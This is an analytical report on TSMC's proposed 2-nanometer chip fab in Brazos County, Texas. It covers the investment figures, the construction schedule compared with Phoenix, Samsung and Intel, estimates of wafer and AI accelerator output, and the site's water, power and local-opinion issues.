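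The White House confirmed the higher figure, $365 billion, to Reuters after TSMC's correction and used it again in a December 5 press release, according to EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026). TSMC's figure is more reliable because TSMC would be spending the money. It also fits the number of planned facilities, which stayed at 12, whereas another $100 billion would pay for about four more.

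#### Why the counts of facilities differ

The figure of 12 comes from the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). It includes fabs and packaging plants but not the research center. The March 2025 plan had eight such facilities, and the July announcement added four.

It isn't clear how many of the 12 facilities will make chips, though some reports call them all fabs. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* describes all four additions as fabs, which would give Phoenix ten fabs and two packaging plants. Wei said in July that the additions would include packaging, so the number of fabs could be lower. Estimates of chip output should therefore assume at most ten fabs.

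None of these announcements includes Texas. The Commerce Department places the facilities in Arizona, TSMC gives $265 billion as its total for Arizona, and GeekRadar calls the Texas plant a separate project with its own approvals. If TSMC built in Brazos County without cutting its Arizona plans, the combined total would be about $288 billion. But it could build in Texas and postpone a later Phoenix fab.

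### Samsung, Intel and Substrate

Samsung announced a $17 billion chip factory in Taylor, northeast of Austin, in November 2021 and expected to open it in the second half of 2024. It built most of the structure but delayed equipping it because it lacked customers. It later moved the opening to 2026 and replaced the planned 4-nanometer process with a 2-nanometer one. In July 2025 Tesla became a major customer for the site through a $16.5 billion chip contract.

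Intel's delay in Ohio is longer. In January 2022, Intel announced two fabs near Columbus for more than $20 billion, with production to start in 2025. It broke ground that September, but in February 2025 it delayed the first fab's opening to 2030 or 2031. Intel said it wanted to match the fab's opening to demand and manage its capital responsibly. On that schedule, the first fab would take at least seven years from groundbreaking to operation, nearly twice as long as TSMC plans for Texas.

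Samsung and Intel had both run fabs in the United States for decades, so inexperience with American construction can't explain most of these delays. Both companies had trouble winning enough outside customers for their most advanced processes. But demand for TSMC's chips is currently strong, and TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 2H27 3nm Mass Production at Arizona Fab 2* (2026) cites Taiwanese reports that customers have fully booked four of the company's American fabs. If demand stays that strong, TSMC is unlikely to leave a finished building in Texas empty.

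A project can stall even earlier, as the proposal by Substrate, the startup behind America's Foundry, shows. The company applied for local tax breaks in Brazos County while still considering New York and Oregon. It hoped to start building by the end of the year it applied and to open in 2030, CoStar reports.

Brazos County signed a tax agreement with the company in 2024. The county would give up 80% of its operating tax on the property's added value for five years, then 50% for another five. In return, the company would have to add $10 billion in taxable value and create 1,800 jobs by the end of 2035. The company had not started construction by late October 2025, according to WTAW.

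TSMC has far more money and experience than Substrate, so the stalled project is a poor guide to whether TSMC would finish a fab. But it shows that a signed tax agreement in Brazos County is weak evidence that construction will start on time.

### How well Phoenix predicts Texas

The table compares the time TSMC allows for Texas with the intervals in Phoenix. TSMC had started work on the first Phoenix fab by June 2021. Construction of the second was already under way when TSMC announced it, so the table uses the latest possible start date.

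| Fab | Construction started | Volume production | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, first | By June 2021 | Fourth quarter of 2024 | About 3.5 years |
| Phoenix, second | By December 2022 | Third quarter of 2027 (target) | About 4.75 years |
| Phoenix, third | April 2025 | End of the decade (target) | Up to about 5.75 years |
| Texas | 2027 (plan) | 2031 (plan) | About 4 years |

TSMC gives years without months for the Texas complex, so construction could take anywhere from a little over three years to nearly five and still fit the plan. If work started in mid-2027 and took as long as it did at the first Phoenix fab, volume production would begin around the end of 2030. At the second fab's pace, it would begin in the spring of 2032.

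The last part of the Texas schedule looks tight. TSMC received its first Phoenix tools in December 2022 and needed about two years to reach volume production. In Texas, it expects to spend most of its tool budget in 2030 and open in 2031. It could still meet that date if the first tools arrived in 2029, or if it opened late in 2031 with only part of the production line running.

TSMC could well build faster in Texas than it did at first in Phoenix. Its first Phoenix fab was also its first advanced fab in the United States, and the company had to learn American building rules, find contractors and train installers during a pandemic. It has since finished one building ahead of schedule and brought production forward. TSMC could take that experience to Texas, along with a building design and a list of suppliers.

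But some of the experience would stay in Arizona. A plumber who has installed ultrapure water lines in three Phoenix fabs may not want to move to College Station, and Texas officials would be reviewing TSMC's plans for the first time. TSMC would also compete for construction workers with Terafab in the next county. The later Phoenix fabs are probably the best guide to how quickly TSMC can now build in the United States, but the first fab better reflects the trouble of opening a new site.

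TSMC's fab in Kumamoto, Japan, suggests that building at a new site needn't be slow. The company started construction in April 2022 and reached volume production less than three years later, at the end of 2024. But that fab uses older, simpler processes, and TSMC's second one nearby was delayed. Wei blamed the delay on concerns about local traffic, Lokmat Times reports. The same problem could easily arise on the roads southwest of College Station.

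TSMC has finished one fab in Phoenix and has another close to production, which is too few to calculate a meaningful average for Texas or a sound percentage chance of opening in 2031. The earlier US projects also overlapped, so the same labor shortages and rising prices affected several of them at once. In rough terms, ordinary construction problems have delayed TSMC by about a year or less, while weak demand has delayed Samsung and Intel by two years or more.

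Demand around 2029 therefore matters more to the Texas schedule than a few months lost to permits or steelwork. TSMC would have to commit most of the $14 billion for tools around that time, which is also about when Wei's forecast of strong demand ends.

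## What a factory opening in 2031 would add to AI chip supply

Judging by its budget, TSMC's proposed Texas fab could make the processors for roughly 5 million to 11 million AI accelerators a year if AI companies bought all its wafers. That would be a lot by 2026 standards, but the fab would be only a few percent of TSMC's advanced capacity. The chips would also need packaging, memory and electricity from somewhere else.

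### Where 2031 falls in TSMC's schedule

TSMC began volume production of N2 in Taiwan in the fourth quarter of 2025. TSMC told analysts that N2 brought in 3% of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The share rose to 8% in the third quarter, compared with 33% for N3 and 28% for the 5-nanometer family, which includes N4 (黃, 2026, *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*). TSMC expects its yearly capacity for the N2 family to more than double in 2027, according to 张's transcript of the October call.

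| Process | Volume production in Taiwan | Volume production in Phoenix |
|---|---|---|
| N3 | Late 2022 | Third quarter of 2027 (target) |
| N2 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | End of the decade (target) |
| A16 | Second half of 2026 (target) | Planned, with no separate date |
| A14 | 2028 (target) | None announced |
| A13 and A12 | 2029 (target) | None announced |

TrendForce (2025) reports that the A16 target dates from October 2025, when Wei said the process was designed for power-hungry computing. A14 is the next full generation after N2. TSMC says A14 will run 10% to 15% faster than N2 at the same power, or use 25% to 30% less power at the same speed, and fit nearly 20% more circuitry into the same area.

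N2 wouldn't be obsolete if a Texas fab opened with it in 2031, even though the process would be more than five years old. TSMC's 5-nanometer family went into production in 2020 and still accounts for more than a quarter of the company's wafer revenue. AI accelerators have also tended to use established processes, partly because very large chips are hard to make on a process that still has many defects.

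### Taiwan's limit on overseas fabs

Taiwan's government limits how advanced TSMC's foreign fabs can be, and can enforce the limit when it reviews the company's investments abroad. In late 2025, officials described the rule as "N-2," meaning that a process used overseas should be two generations behind the newest one in Taiwan. They had previously described a gap of one generation.

The effect on Texas depends on what counts as a generation. TSMC calls A14 a full step from N2, which suggests that A16 is a later version of N2 rather than a new generation. But Phoenix is due to start N3 in 2027, when N2 and A16 should be the newest processes in Taiwan. N3 would then be two generations behind only if A16 counts as its own generation. Otherwise, Phoenix would need an exception from the government.

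The other unknown is whether A14's successor will be in production by 2031. TSMC has started a new full generation about every two or three years, so it could be. The table applies a strict N-2 rule to each case.

| | A14 family still the newest in Taiwan | A14's successor in production |
|---|---|---|
| A16 counts as a generation | N2 allowed in Texas | A16 allowed |
| A16 counts as part of N2 | N3 allowed | N2 and A16 allowed |

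For a factory opening in 2031, "2-nanometer or more advanced" most likely means N2 or A16. This fits the schedule in Phoenix, where N3 will arrive about four and three-quarter years after it started in Taiwan. The same delay would bring A16 to the United States around 2031. Making A14 in Texas that year would probably require Taiwan to relax its rule on overseas production, which it could do under American pressure.

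TSMC's tool orders may give an early clue about which process the Texas factory will use. The company plans to adopt High-NA extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print finer lines, from 2030, when it would also buy most of the Texas tools. The N2 process doesn't need these machines, so an order for Texas would suggest a newer one.

### How many wafers the fab could make

TSMC's earlier plans offer a way to estimate the fab's capacity. In December 2022 the company said its first two Phoenix fabs would cost $40 billion and make more than 600,000 wafers a year, or about 50,000 a month:

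$40 billion ÷ 50,000 = $800,000 for each wafer of monthly capacity

$22.6 billion ÷ $800,000 = about 28,000 wafers a month

The true figure could be lower, because those two fabs were to use older processes and tool prices have risen since. If capacity in Texas cost 40% more than at those fabs, the same budget would pay for about 20,000 wafers a month. The figure could also be higher. International Business Strategies, a consulting firm, estimated in 2023 that a 2-nanometer fab making 50,000 wafers a month would cost about $28 billion. At that price, TSMC's budget would pay for capacity of about 40,000 wafers a month.

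A range of 20,000 to 40,000 is therefore reasonable, with 28,000 as a working figure. These figures are for full output, which the fab might not reach until 2032 or later.

### From wafers to AI accelerators

Suppose each accelerator uses two processor chips of 800 square millimeters, close to the largest size a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Nvidia's recent accelerators also join two very large chips. A standard formula estimates how many chips of area S fit on a round wafer of diameter d, with the second term removing the incomplete ones at the edge:

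chips per wafer = πd² ÷ 4S − πd ÷ √(2S)

= 88 − 24 = about 64

Some of those 64 chips will have defects. If a wafer has an average of 0.1 randomly placed defects per square centimeter, only about 45% of chips this large will have none, compared with about 90% of chips the size of a phone processor. Designers can still sell many of the flawed chips by building in spare circuits and switching off the faulty parts. The example assumes that 70% are usable:

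64 × 0.70 ÷ 2 = about 22.4 accelerators per wafer

The next table shows this figure multiplied by the number of wafers produced in a year. The last column is based on 12%, the share of advanced wafers that the main AI chip designers used in 2025.

| Wafers a month | All wafers for AI | Half for AI | 12% for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 5.4 million a year | 2.7 million | 0.6 million |
| 28,000 | 7.5 million | 3.8 million | 0.9 million |
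| 40,000 | 10.8 million | 5.4 million | 1.3 million |

The yield assumption matters about as much as the size of the fab. If the fab made 28,000 wafers a month, all for AI, a 50% yield would give 5.4 million accelerators a year and an 85% yield about 9.1 million. If each accelerator used four large chips instead of two, every number in the table would halve, though each accelerator would do more work.

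Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPU accelerators in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Data Insights*, a series of short studies by the research group Epoch AI. That is a pace of 3.2 million a year. A 28,000-wafer fab making only AI chips could supply the processors for more than twice that many accelerators of the size in the example.

### How that compares with TSMC's capacity

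TSMC doesn't publish its capacity for each process, but we can estimate it roughly from revenue. Sales were $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. About 85% probably came from wafers, since StatementDog lists advanced packaging at a low-teens percentage of expected 2026 revenue. N2's 8% share of wafer revenue would then be about $3.2 billion. At $30,000 a wafer, the price that industry reports usually give, TSMC would have sold about 35,000 N2 wafers a month.

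TSMC earned about $27 billion that quarter from its 5-nanometer family and newer processes. At an average of $20,000 a wafer, that is roughly 450,000 wafers a month. A Texas fab making 28,000 wafers a month would equal about 80% of TSMC's monthly N2 wafer sales in that quarter, but only 6% of its monthly wafer sales across all these processes.

The Texas fab's share of TSMC's advanced output would be smaller by 2031, because TSMC plans 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and another five or six abroad. If TSMC's advanced output doubled, the Texas fab would account for about 3% of it. Phoenix could have up to ten fabs, and at 25,000 wafers a month each, ten would make nearly nine times as much as the Texas fab.

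### How fast AI computing supply is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. Growth was about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 led a surge in sales. Epoch AI also sees signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

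Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* draws on company accounts, analysts' estimates and news reports. For Nvidia, it divides the company's revenue from computing products among chip models using estimated prices. It then converts each model into H100-equivalents by comparing its peak rate of 8-bit operations, a common type of AI arithmetic, with the H100's. A chip that can do 2.3 times as many operations per second counts as 2.3 H100s.

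Most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals span about a factor of two. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in those for Amazon, which discloses little. Peak speed also overstates what a chip achieves when it has to wait for data. These problems affect the growth rate less than the totals, because an error that stays the same each year cancels out.

A simple formula extends the recent pace:

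growth multiple = 2.5^t, where t is the number of years

From late October 2026, when Epoch AI published the estimate, to the start of 2031 is about 4.2 years, which gives a multiple of about 45. By October 2031 it would be almost 100. Small changes in the yearly rate make an enormous difference:

| Growth per year | Start of 2031 | October 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 5 times | 8 times |
| 2-fold | 18 times | 32 times |
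| 2.5-fold | 45 times | 98 times |
| 3.3-fold | 145 times | 391 times |

The last row uses Epoch AI's growth rate for total computing capacity since 2022, a period that includes the 2023 surge. It shows how much the result depends on the measure and years chosen, though the rate isn't a direct alternative to the 2.5-fold estimate, which is for quarterly sales.

These multiples are arithmetic, not forecasts. The formula leaves out factories, electricity and customers' budgets, and quarterly sales can't grow 45-fold unless all three keep up. Even if chips did 40% more work per watt each year, those sold in one quarter of early 2031 would need about 11 times as much electricity as those sold in a quarter now.

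A 45-fold increase would also require much more manufacturing. If AI chip designers had taken all the advanced wafers TSMC made in 2025, instead of 12%, they could have had about eight times as many chips. The rest of the increase would have to come from new fabs and better designs.

### Packaging and memory

The 12% figure comes from Epoch AI's research on the parts inside AI chips. *The Machine Behind AI*, an online guide to AI hardware, reports its finding that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 90% of the world's supply of both CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but 12% of advanced logic production. CoWoS is TSMC's main advanced packaging method, and high-bandwidth memory is the stacked memory beside the processor.

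Epoch AI calculates these shares by converting its estimates of chip sales into wafers, packages and memory, using each chip's size, yield and memory capacity. It dates demand for processor wafers 12 weeks before the sale, and demand for packaging and memory eight weeks before, because factories use the parts before the finished product is sold. Epoch AI ran the calculation 10,000 times with different assumptions and checked its annual totals against analysts' estimates.

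The wafer share is a less certain guide to 2031 than the other two. The data end in 2025 and cover only the 3- and 5-nanometer families, and Epoch AI warns that errors in its estimates of chip size and yield affect every share. AI companies have also bought many more chips since then. But ordinary errors can't explain the gap between 12% and 90%, so in 2025, extra wafers alone would not have produced many more accelerators.

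Wafers have since become scarce as well. TSMC's fabs ran at 96.6% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to S&P Global. Wei said in January that the supply of TSMC wafers held back AI more than the supply of electricity did. In July he said packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth," and welcomed a rival packaging technology because it would help TSMC sell more wafers.

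The reported plans for Texas don't include an advanced packaging plant, so finished wafers would probably go to one of these places:

- TSMC's planned packaging plants in Phoenix
- an outside contractor, such as Amkor, which is building a plant near Phoenix
- TSMC's existing packaging plants in Taiwan

Distance is a minor problem, because wafers are light and valuable. A month's output of 28,000 would fill about 1,100 standard 25-wafer boxes. Packaging capacity is a bigger problem. If a packaging wafer holds 10 to 15 accelerators, a Texas fab working only for AI would need 42,000 to 63,000 packaging wafers a month. Live in the Future, a technology site, puts TSMC's late-2026 target for CoWoS, its advanced packaging process, at 130,000 wafers a month, up from about 60,000 in early 2025. The Texas fab could therefore use a third to a half of that target.

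TSMC has several years to build more packaging capacity, but packages are also getting bigger. It already makes packages five times the maximum area of a single chip and is developing versions nine and 14 times that area. Fewer of these larger packages fit on a round wafer, which is one reason TSMC is developing a way to package chips on rectangular panels.

Memory is further outside TSMC's control. Making 7.5 million accelerators a year would take 60 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, at eight stacks each. Wei joked in July that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin. Such a high margin suggests memory is very scarce, and it gives memory makers a strong reason to expand before 2031.

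### Electricity for the finished chips

Accelerators are useful only once data centers have the electricity to run them. If a Texas fab devoted to AI made 7.5 million accelerators a year and each drew 1.5 kilowatts, a year's output would draw about 11 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that a data center uses roughly twice as much power as its AI chips alone, because servers, networks and cooling also need electricity. Running a year's output could then take about 22 gigawatts, as much as 20 large nuclear reactors produce.

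Operators could free up some of that power by retiring older, less efficient chips. They could also build data centers in many countries to spread the demand across several grids. But if data centers can't get enough power in the 2030s, a new fab would mostly help operators replace old chips with better ones, and total computing power would grow more slowly than chip production.

### Whether 2031 is too late

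The Texas fab would open too late to relieve the 2026 shortage. TSMC is addressing that shortage with N3 fabs that should open much sooner: one in Tainan in the first half of 2027, Phoenix's second fab later that year, and two more in 2028, one in Tainan and one in Japan. It is also converting 5-nanometer tools to make N3 wafers. Until recently, TSMC usually stopped adding capacity for a process once capacity reached its target, so the N3 expansion suggests demand has exceeded its plans.

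2031 is a normal opening date for a fab that TSMC starts planning in 2026. Wei says it takes more than five years to develop a process and a product, prepare the capacity and reach high-volume production. A company that waited for a shortage before planning a fab would always be late. The case for this additional fab depends on whether customers will need it in the 2030s.

The Texas fab could be needed even if AI grows much more slowly than it has recently. If demand for TSMC's advanced wafers rose 15% a year, it would double in five years, from about 450,000 wafers a month to 900,000. Meeting it would take about 16 new fabs the size of the Texas one. TSMC already plans 18 or 19 new facilities, but some are packaging plants, so growth of around 15% would require most of that expansion. Faster growth would make the case for building the Texas fab fairly strong, while slower growth could leave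 TSMC with more fabs than it needs.

Customers may also have more choice by 2031. Samsung aims to begin trial production of 2-nanometer chips in Taylor, Texas, by the end of 2026 and full production in 2027, yam News reports. If Samsung's process works well, the company could take some of the demand TSMC expects.

A new Texas fab would also add less to world supply if lithography machines were the main constraint. TSMC would then have to choose between sending a machine to Texas and sending it to Phoenix or Taiwan. An analyst on the July call said ASML planned to expand production of its extreme-ultraviolet machines for 2028. If that expansion is large enough, TSMC could equip a Texas fab in 2030 without taking machines from its other sites.

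## Water, power and local opinion in Brazos County

TSMC's proposed fab would probably take in 1 million to 3 million gallons of water a day and draw at least 120 megawatts of electricity. The region could plausibly supply both. But as of December 8, neither TSMC nor Brazos County appeared to have said publicly how much water and power the fab would need, where the water would come from or how the fab would connect to the grid.

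### Why a fab needs so much water

A fab rinses each wafer many times, because chemicals or particles left from one step can spoil the next. Tap water would leave minerals behind, so the fab makes its own ultrapure water. Filters catch particles, fine membranes hold back dissolved salts, resins remove most of the remaining charged atoms, and ultraviolet light breaks down traces of organic matter. Some of the incoming water leaves as salty waste, so each gallon of ultrapure water takes more than a gallon of tap water.

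The fab also uses water to wash its exhaust gases and to cool its machines and air. Much of the cooling water evaporates.

To recycle water, the fab needs separate drains for different kinds of wastewater. It can purify lightly used rinse water to use on wafers again, and send dirtier water to cooling towers. Water containing acids, metals or fluoride needs more treatment before the fab can reuse or discharge it.

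Chipmakers worldwide use almost as much water as New York City, according to an S&P Global Ratings report described by Fortune (2024). S&P warned that mishandling water scarcity could damage a chipmaker's operations and credit rating. Factories and power plants account for most of the water used for AI. Cooling data centers accounts for only about 4%, according to an analysis covered in *Most new U.S. AI data centers are being built in drought zones* (James, 2026).

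### An estimate for Texas

TSMC's first Phoenix fab is the closest comparison. The company planned it for 20,000 wafers a month and said it would need about 4.7 million gallons of water a day before recycling. TSMC has said it recycles about 65% of the water there. In August 2025 it started building a 15-acre treatment plant to reuse "nearly every drop of water," according to Axios' *TSMC building water reclamation plant for Phoenix facilities* (2025). The company aims to raise the recycling rate to about 90%.

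The fresh water a fab needs depends on both its total use and its recycling rate:

fresh water = total use × (1 − recycling rate)

The table scales the Phoenix figure to the range of sizes the Texas budget might buy. The results are estimates, in millions of gallons a day.

| Wafers a month | Total use | Fresh water at 65% recycling | Fresh water at 90% recycling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 4.7 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
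| 28,000 | 6.6 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 40,000 | 9.4 | 3.3 | 0.9 |

TSMC's record in Taiwan suggests that the last column is too low. In 2023 the company used roughly 100 million cubic meters of water, mostly in Taiwan, and shipped about 12 million wafers. That is about 2,200 gallons per wafer, or 2 million gallons a day for a fab making 28,000 wafers a month. TSMC reports recycling well over 80% of its process water, but that rate excludes other uses, such as cooling.

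Keisuke Ikehata, a water treatment specialist at Texas State University, gave a similar independent estimate. He told the Texas Tribune (2026) that a typical North American chip plant might need 1 million to 2 million gallons a day. A 2-nanometer fab could need more because its wafers go through more steps.

A fab of this size could need 1 million to 3 million gallons of water a day, enough to supply roughly 3,300 to 10,000 homes at the American household average of about 300 gallons a day. Four such fabs on the same land could need 4 million to 12 million, although TSMC's budget probably covers only one.

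### The aquifer and the export dispute

Bryan and College Station get much of their water from the Simsboro, a layer of water-bearing sand in the Carrizo-Wilcox Aquifer, according to *The Simsboro aquifer dispute and what it means for Brazos County water*, a local guide from Texas Porch. The Brazos Valley Groundwater Conservation District regulates pumping from it in Brazos and Robertson counties.

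Texas landowners own the groundwater beneath their land, but a groundwater district can limit how much they pump. Neighboring districts agree on how far water levels may fall over several decades. The state then uses a computer model to estimate how much can be pumped without exceeding that limit. A district's permits can add up to more than this amount because many permit holders pump less than they are allowed.

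The district has already approved permits for projects much larger than one fab. Upwell planned to pump up to 89 million gallons a day from a well field in Robertson County and send the water to growing cities elsewhere in Central Texas. Bryan, College Station, Brazos County and the Texas A&M University System filed a formal protest and a lawsuit to stop the plan, according to the City of Bryan. *‘Water is the new oil’ as Texas cities square off over aquifers* (Texas Climate News, 2025) describes the case as a possible prelude to wider conflicts as cities outgrow their supplies.

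The proposed fab would use about 1% to 3% as much water as Upwell's project, so it alone is unlikely to determine the aquifer's future. It would still add to the demand from local growth and exports, and heavy pumping near private wells could force their owners to lower their pumps or drill deeper.

Brazos County would have to explain why it opposed sending groundwater away but would welcome a large new water user at home. It could reasonably answer that the fab would need far less water and would bring jobs and tax revenue to the county. That answer would be more convincing if TSMC published its expected water use and committed to a recycling rate.

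Other chip factories also depend on the region's groundwater. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that a newly built pipeline would soon supply Taylor, including Samsung's complex there. Alan Day, the groundwater district's manager, sympathized with Bryan and College Station, even though the district was the defendant in their lawsuit. In August 2025, more than a year before TSMC's interest in the county became public, Day posted on the district's website Manufacturing Dive's *Semiconductor industry faces water, sustainability challenges* (2025), an article about the industry's growing demand for ultrapure water.

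### River water and treated wastewater

TSMC could avoid some of these problems by using the Brazos River, which runs along the county's southwestern edge. The company would need its own water right or a contract with a supplier that holds one. The river's flow varies widely, so TSMC would want stored water from upstream reservoirs in dry years. Natural salt deposits farther up the basin also make the river fairly salty, which would raise the cost of purifying the water.

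Treated city wastewater is another option. TSMC already uses it in Tainan, Taiwan, and cities produce it even in a drought. But reusing it requires pipes and another treatment plant, and takes water away from anyone downstream who relies on it.

Phoenix, which is much drier, faced similar questions. City officials said they had enough water for TSMC, though Cynthia Campbell, a city water adviser, told Fortune that supplying a lot of it to one facility was "an economic tradeoff." The same is true in Brazos County. Even if the aquifer and river hold enough water for the fab, someone has to pay for wells, pipes and treatment, and the public doesn't yet know how much TSMC would pay.

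### Electricity

A fab runs day and night, and its pumps, fans and chillers use a large share of its power. A single extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine draws about a megawatt. TSMC has said its first Phoenix fab needs about 2.85 gigawatt-hours a day, an average of roughly 120 megawatts. If that figure is scaled in the same way as the water figures, a Texas fab would need about 120 to 240 megawatts. It could need more, because 2-nanometer chips require more lithography.

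The fab would add 0.1% to 0.3% to peak demand on the main Texas grid, which reached about 85,500 megawatts in August 2023. Its local effect would be larger because TSMC would need new substations and probably new high-voltage lines, which can take years to plan and build.

The fab would also join many other large customers waiting for a grid connection. Data centers account for about 89% of the projects seeking a connection, the Texas Tribune (2026) reported in June, although energy experts doubt that all of them will be built. Grid planners therefore can't easily tell how much power and transmission the state will need in 2031.

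A fab needs reliable power as much as it needs enough power. A voltage dip lasting a fraction of a second can stop machines and ruin the wafers inside them. Batteries can keep sensitive equipment running through such a dip, and generators can power safety systems for longer, but few fabs could run normally on backup power. Samsung said the 2021 winter storm affected about 71,000 wafers at its Austin site.

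SpaceX has proposed a different solution for Terafab. At a Grimes County meeting on August 5, its representatives promised to build gas-fired power plants, recycle water and avoid depleting local supplies (Graves, 2026, *SpaceX Terafab representatives answer questions at Grimes County Commissioners Court*). Gas plants on site would make Terafab less dependent on the grid, but they would add air pollution and need a reliable gas supply.

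Texas A&M has also invited four companies to build small nuclear reactors at its RELLIS campus in Bryan. Such reactors have little or no commercial record in the United States, so TSMC couldn't safely count on them for a factory that would need power by about 2030.

### The town hall and the private talks

By the December 7 town hall, groundwater was a public issue, as were the factory's location and the private talks, both of which residents were questioning, according to Darko. Four days earlier, Darko (2026) had written in *TSMC eyes Brazos Valley for new chip factory* that residents needed to know how the factory would affect the local water supply.

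Texas law allows much of the secrecy. Officials can discuss incentives for a company in a closed session and withhold the details of an offer until they reach an agreement, but they must vote in public. This keeps rival sites from seeing and matching the offer, but residents may learn the terms too late to influence them.

In a similar dispute, Grimes County Citizens for Responsible Development sued Grimes County for records about Terafab (Graves, 2026, *Citizens group sues Grimes County for public records tied to SpaceX TeraFab*). One issue in the case is how much business information a company can keep private. If the group wins, Brazos County may find it harder to withhold similar records.

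The location matters partly because of traffic. TSMC expects a peak of 18,000 construction workers. If two-thirds came on a given day, averaging 1.3 people per vehicle, they would arrive in about 9,000 vehicles. One lane of an ordinary two-lane road can carry roughly 1,700 vehicles an hour, so 9,000 would fill it for more than five hours. Staggered shifts, buses and several entrances would help, but the county would probably still need to widen roads.

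### The case for the factory

Supporters can point to 2,099 permanent jobs paying an average of more than $130,000. Texas A&M dominates the local economy. A large private employer would give the county another source of income and give more of the university's graduates a reason to stay.

The factory would also bring in local tax. Brazos County charges roughly 40 cents per $100 of taxable value, so each $1 billion of value would bring it about $4 million a year. A county tax break could cut most of that revenue for several years. If the county gave up 90%, as Grimes County did for Terafab, it would receive about $400,000 a year for each $1 billion. The benefit to other taxpayers depends heavily on terms the county hasn't published.

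Texas A&M has its own reasons to want a fab nearby. In April 2026 it broke ground on a semiconductor institute costing more than $200 million, which will expand training, manufacturing and research, according to Community Impact's *Bryan* (2026). The Battalion, the university's student newspaper, reported that speakers at the ceremony said the institute would train people for well-paid jobs and give companies a research partner. They made this case for the institute months before TSMC's application became public, but a fab a few miles away would strengthen it by giving trainees a potential employer.

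Taylor's experience with Samsung supports part of this case. Before Samsung chose the site, a county official said the company would offer 24 internships a year for 30 years. In 2022, while the factory was still under construction, Samsung gave $1.19 million to local schools, charities and other groups, according to the City of Taylor's *Samsung Austin Semiconductor*. The city also reports extra sales tax revenue, so a town can gain from a factory long before the factory makes chips. But this is the city's own account, and the donations are tiny compared with the tax breaks such projects receive.

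### How much the meetings reveal about public opinion

Public comments on Samsung's plan in September 2021 were mostly favorable, according to Community Impact (2021). One neighbor worried about the location and flooding but did not oppose the company. Grimes County commissioners heard opposition to Terafab in May 2026 and made no statements in response, according to WTAW's *Space X Proposed Project At Gibbons Creek Lake Generates Opposing Comments* (2026).

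In September 2025, College Station residents filled a barbecue restaurant to oppose a large data facility, citing noise, energy use and disruption to the neighborhood, the BCS Chronicle reported. The city council rejected the plan that week. The council would have less power over TSMC's project because the site is outside the city limits.

These meetings are good evidence of which concerns exist, and sometimes of problems officials have missed, such as a road that floods, but not of how common those concerns are. People who strongly oppose a project, live beside it or expect to profit from it are more likely to attend than people with mild views. Even 500 people would be about 0.2% of Brazos County's population.

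There doesn't appear to have been a poll or public vote on the TSMC proposal. A poll of 400 randomly selected residents would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, small enough to tell broad support from broad opposition. The school board's vote will show whether its elected members support the school-tax reduction, but not whether residents want the factory.

### Permits and studies to look for

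Several documents could replace these estimates with firmer figures.

| Document | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Water supply contract | The source, the maximum daily volume and who pays for pipes |
| Groundwater permit, if TSMC drills wells | How much it could pump and for what use |
| State wastewater permit | How much it could discharge, where, and with what pollutants |
| State air permit | Expected emissions, including those from generators |
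| Grid connection study | Power demand, new lines and the connection date |
| Traffic study | Vehicle numbers and the road work needed |

High-volume wells in the county typically need an operating permit from the groundwater district, according to Texas Porch's *Groundwater wells and permits in Brazos County*. If TSMC bought water from a city instead, its use might appear only in the supply contract. A permit sets only a maximum, so the public would need meter readings after the fab opened to know how much water it used.

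TSMC would need to apply for some of these permits soon to start construction in 2027. The air permit is especially useful to watch because Texas generally requires companies to get one before building a major new source of pollution.
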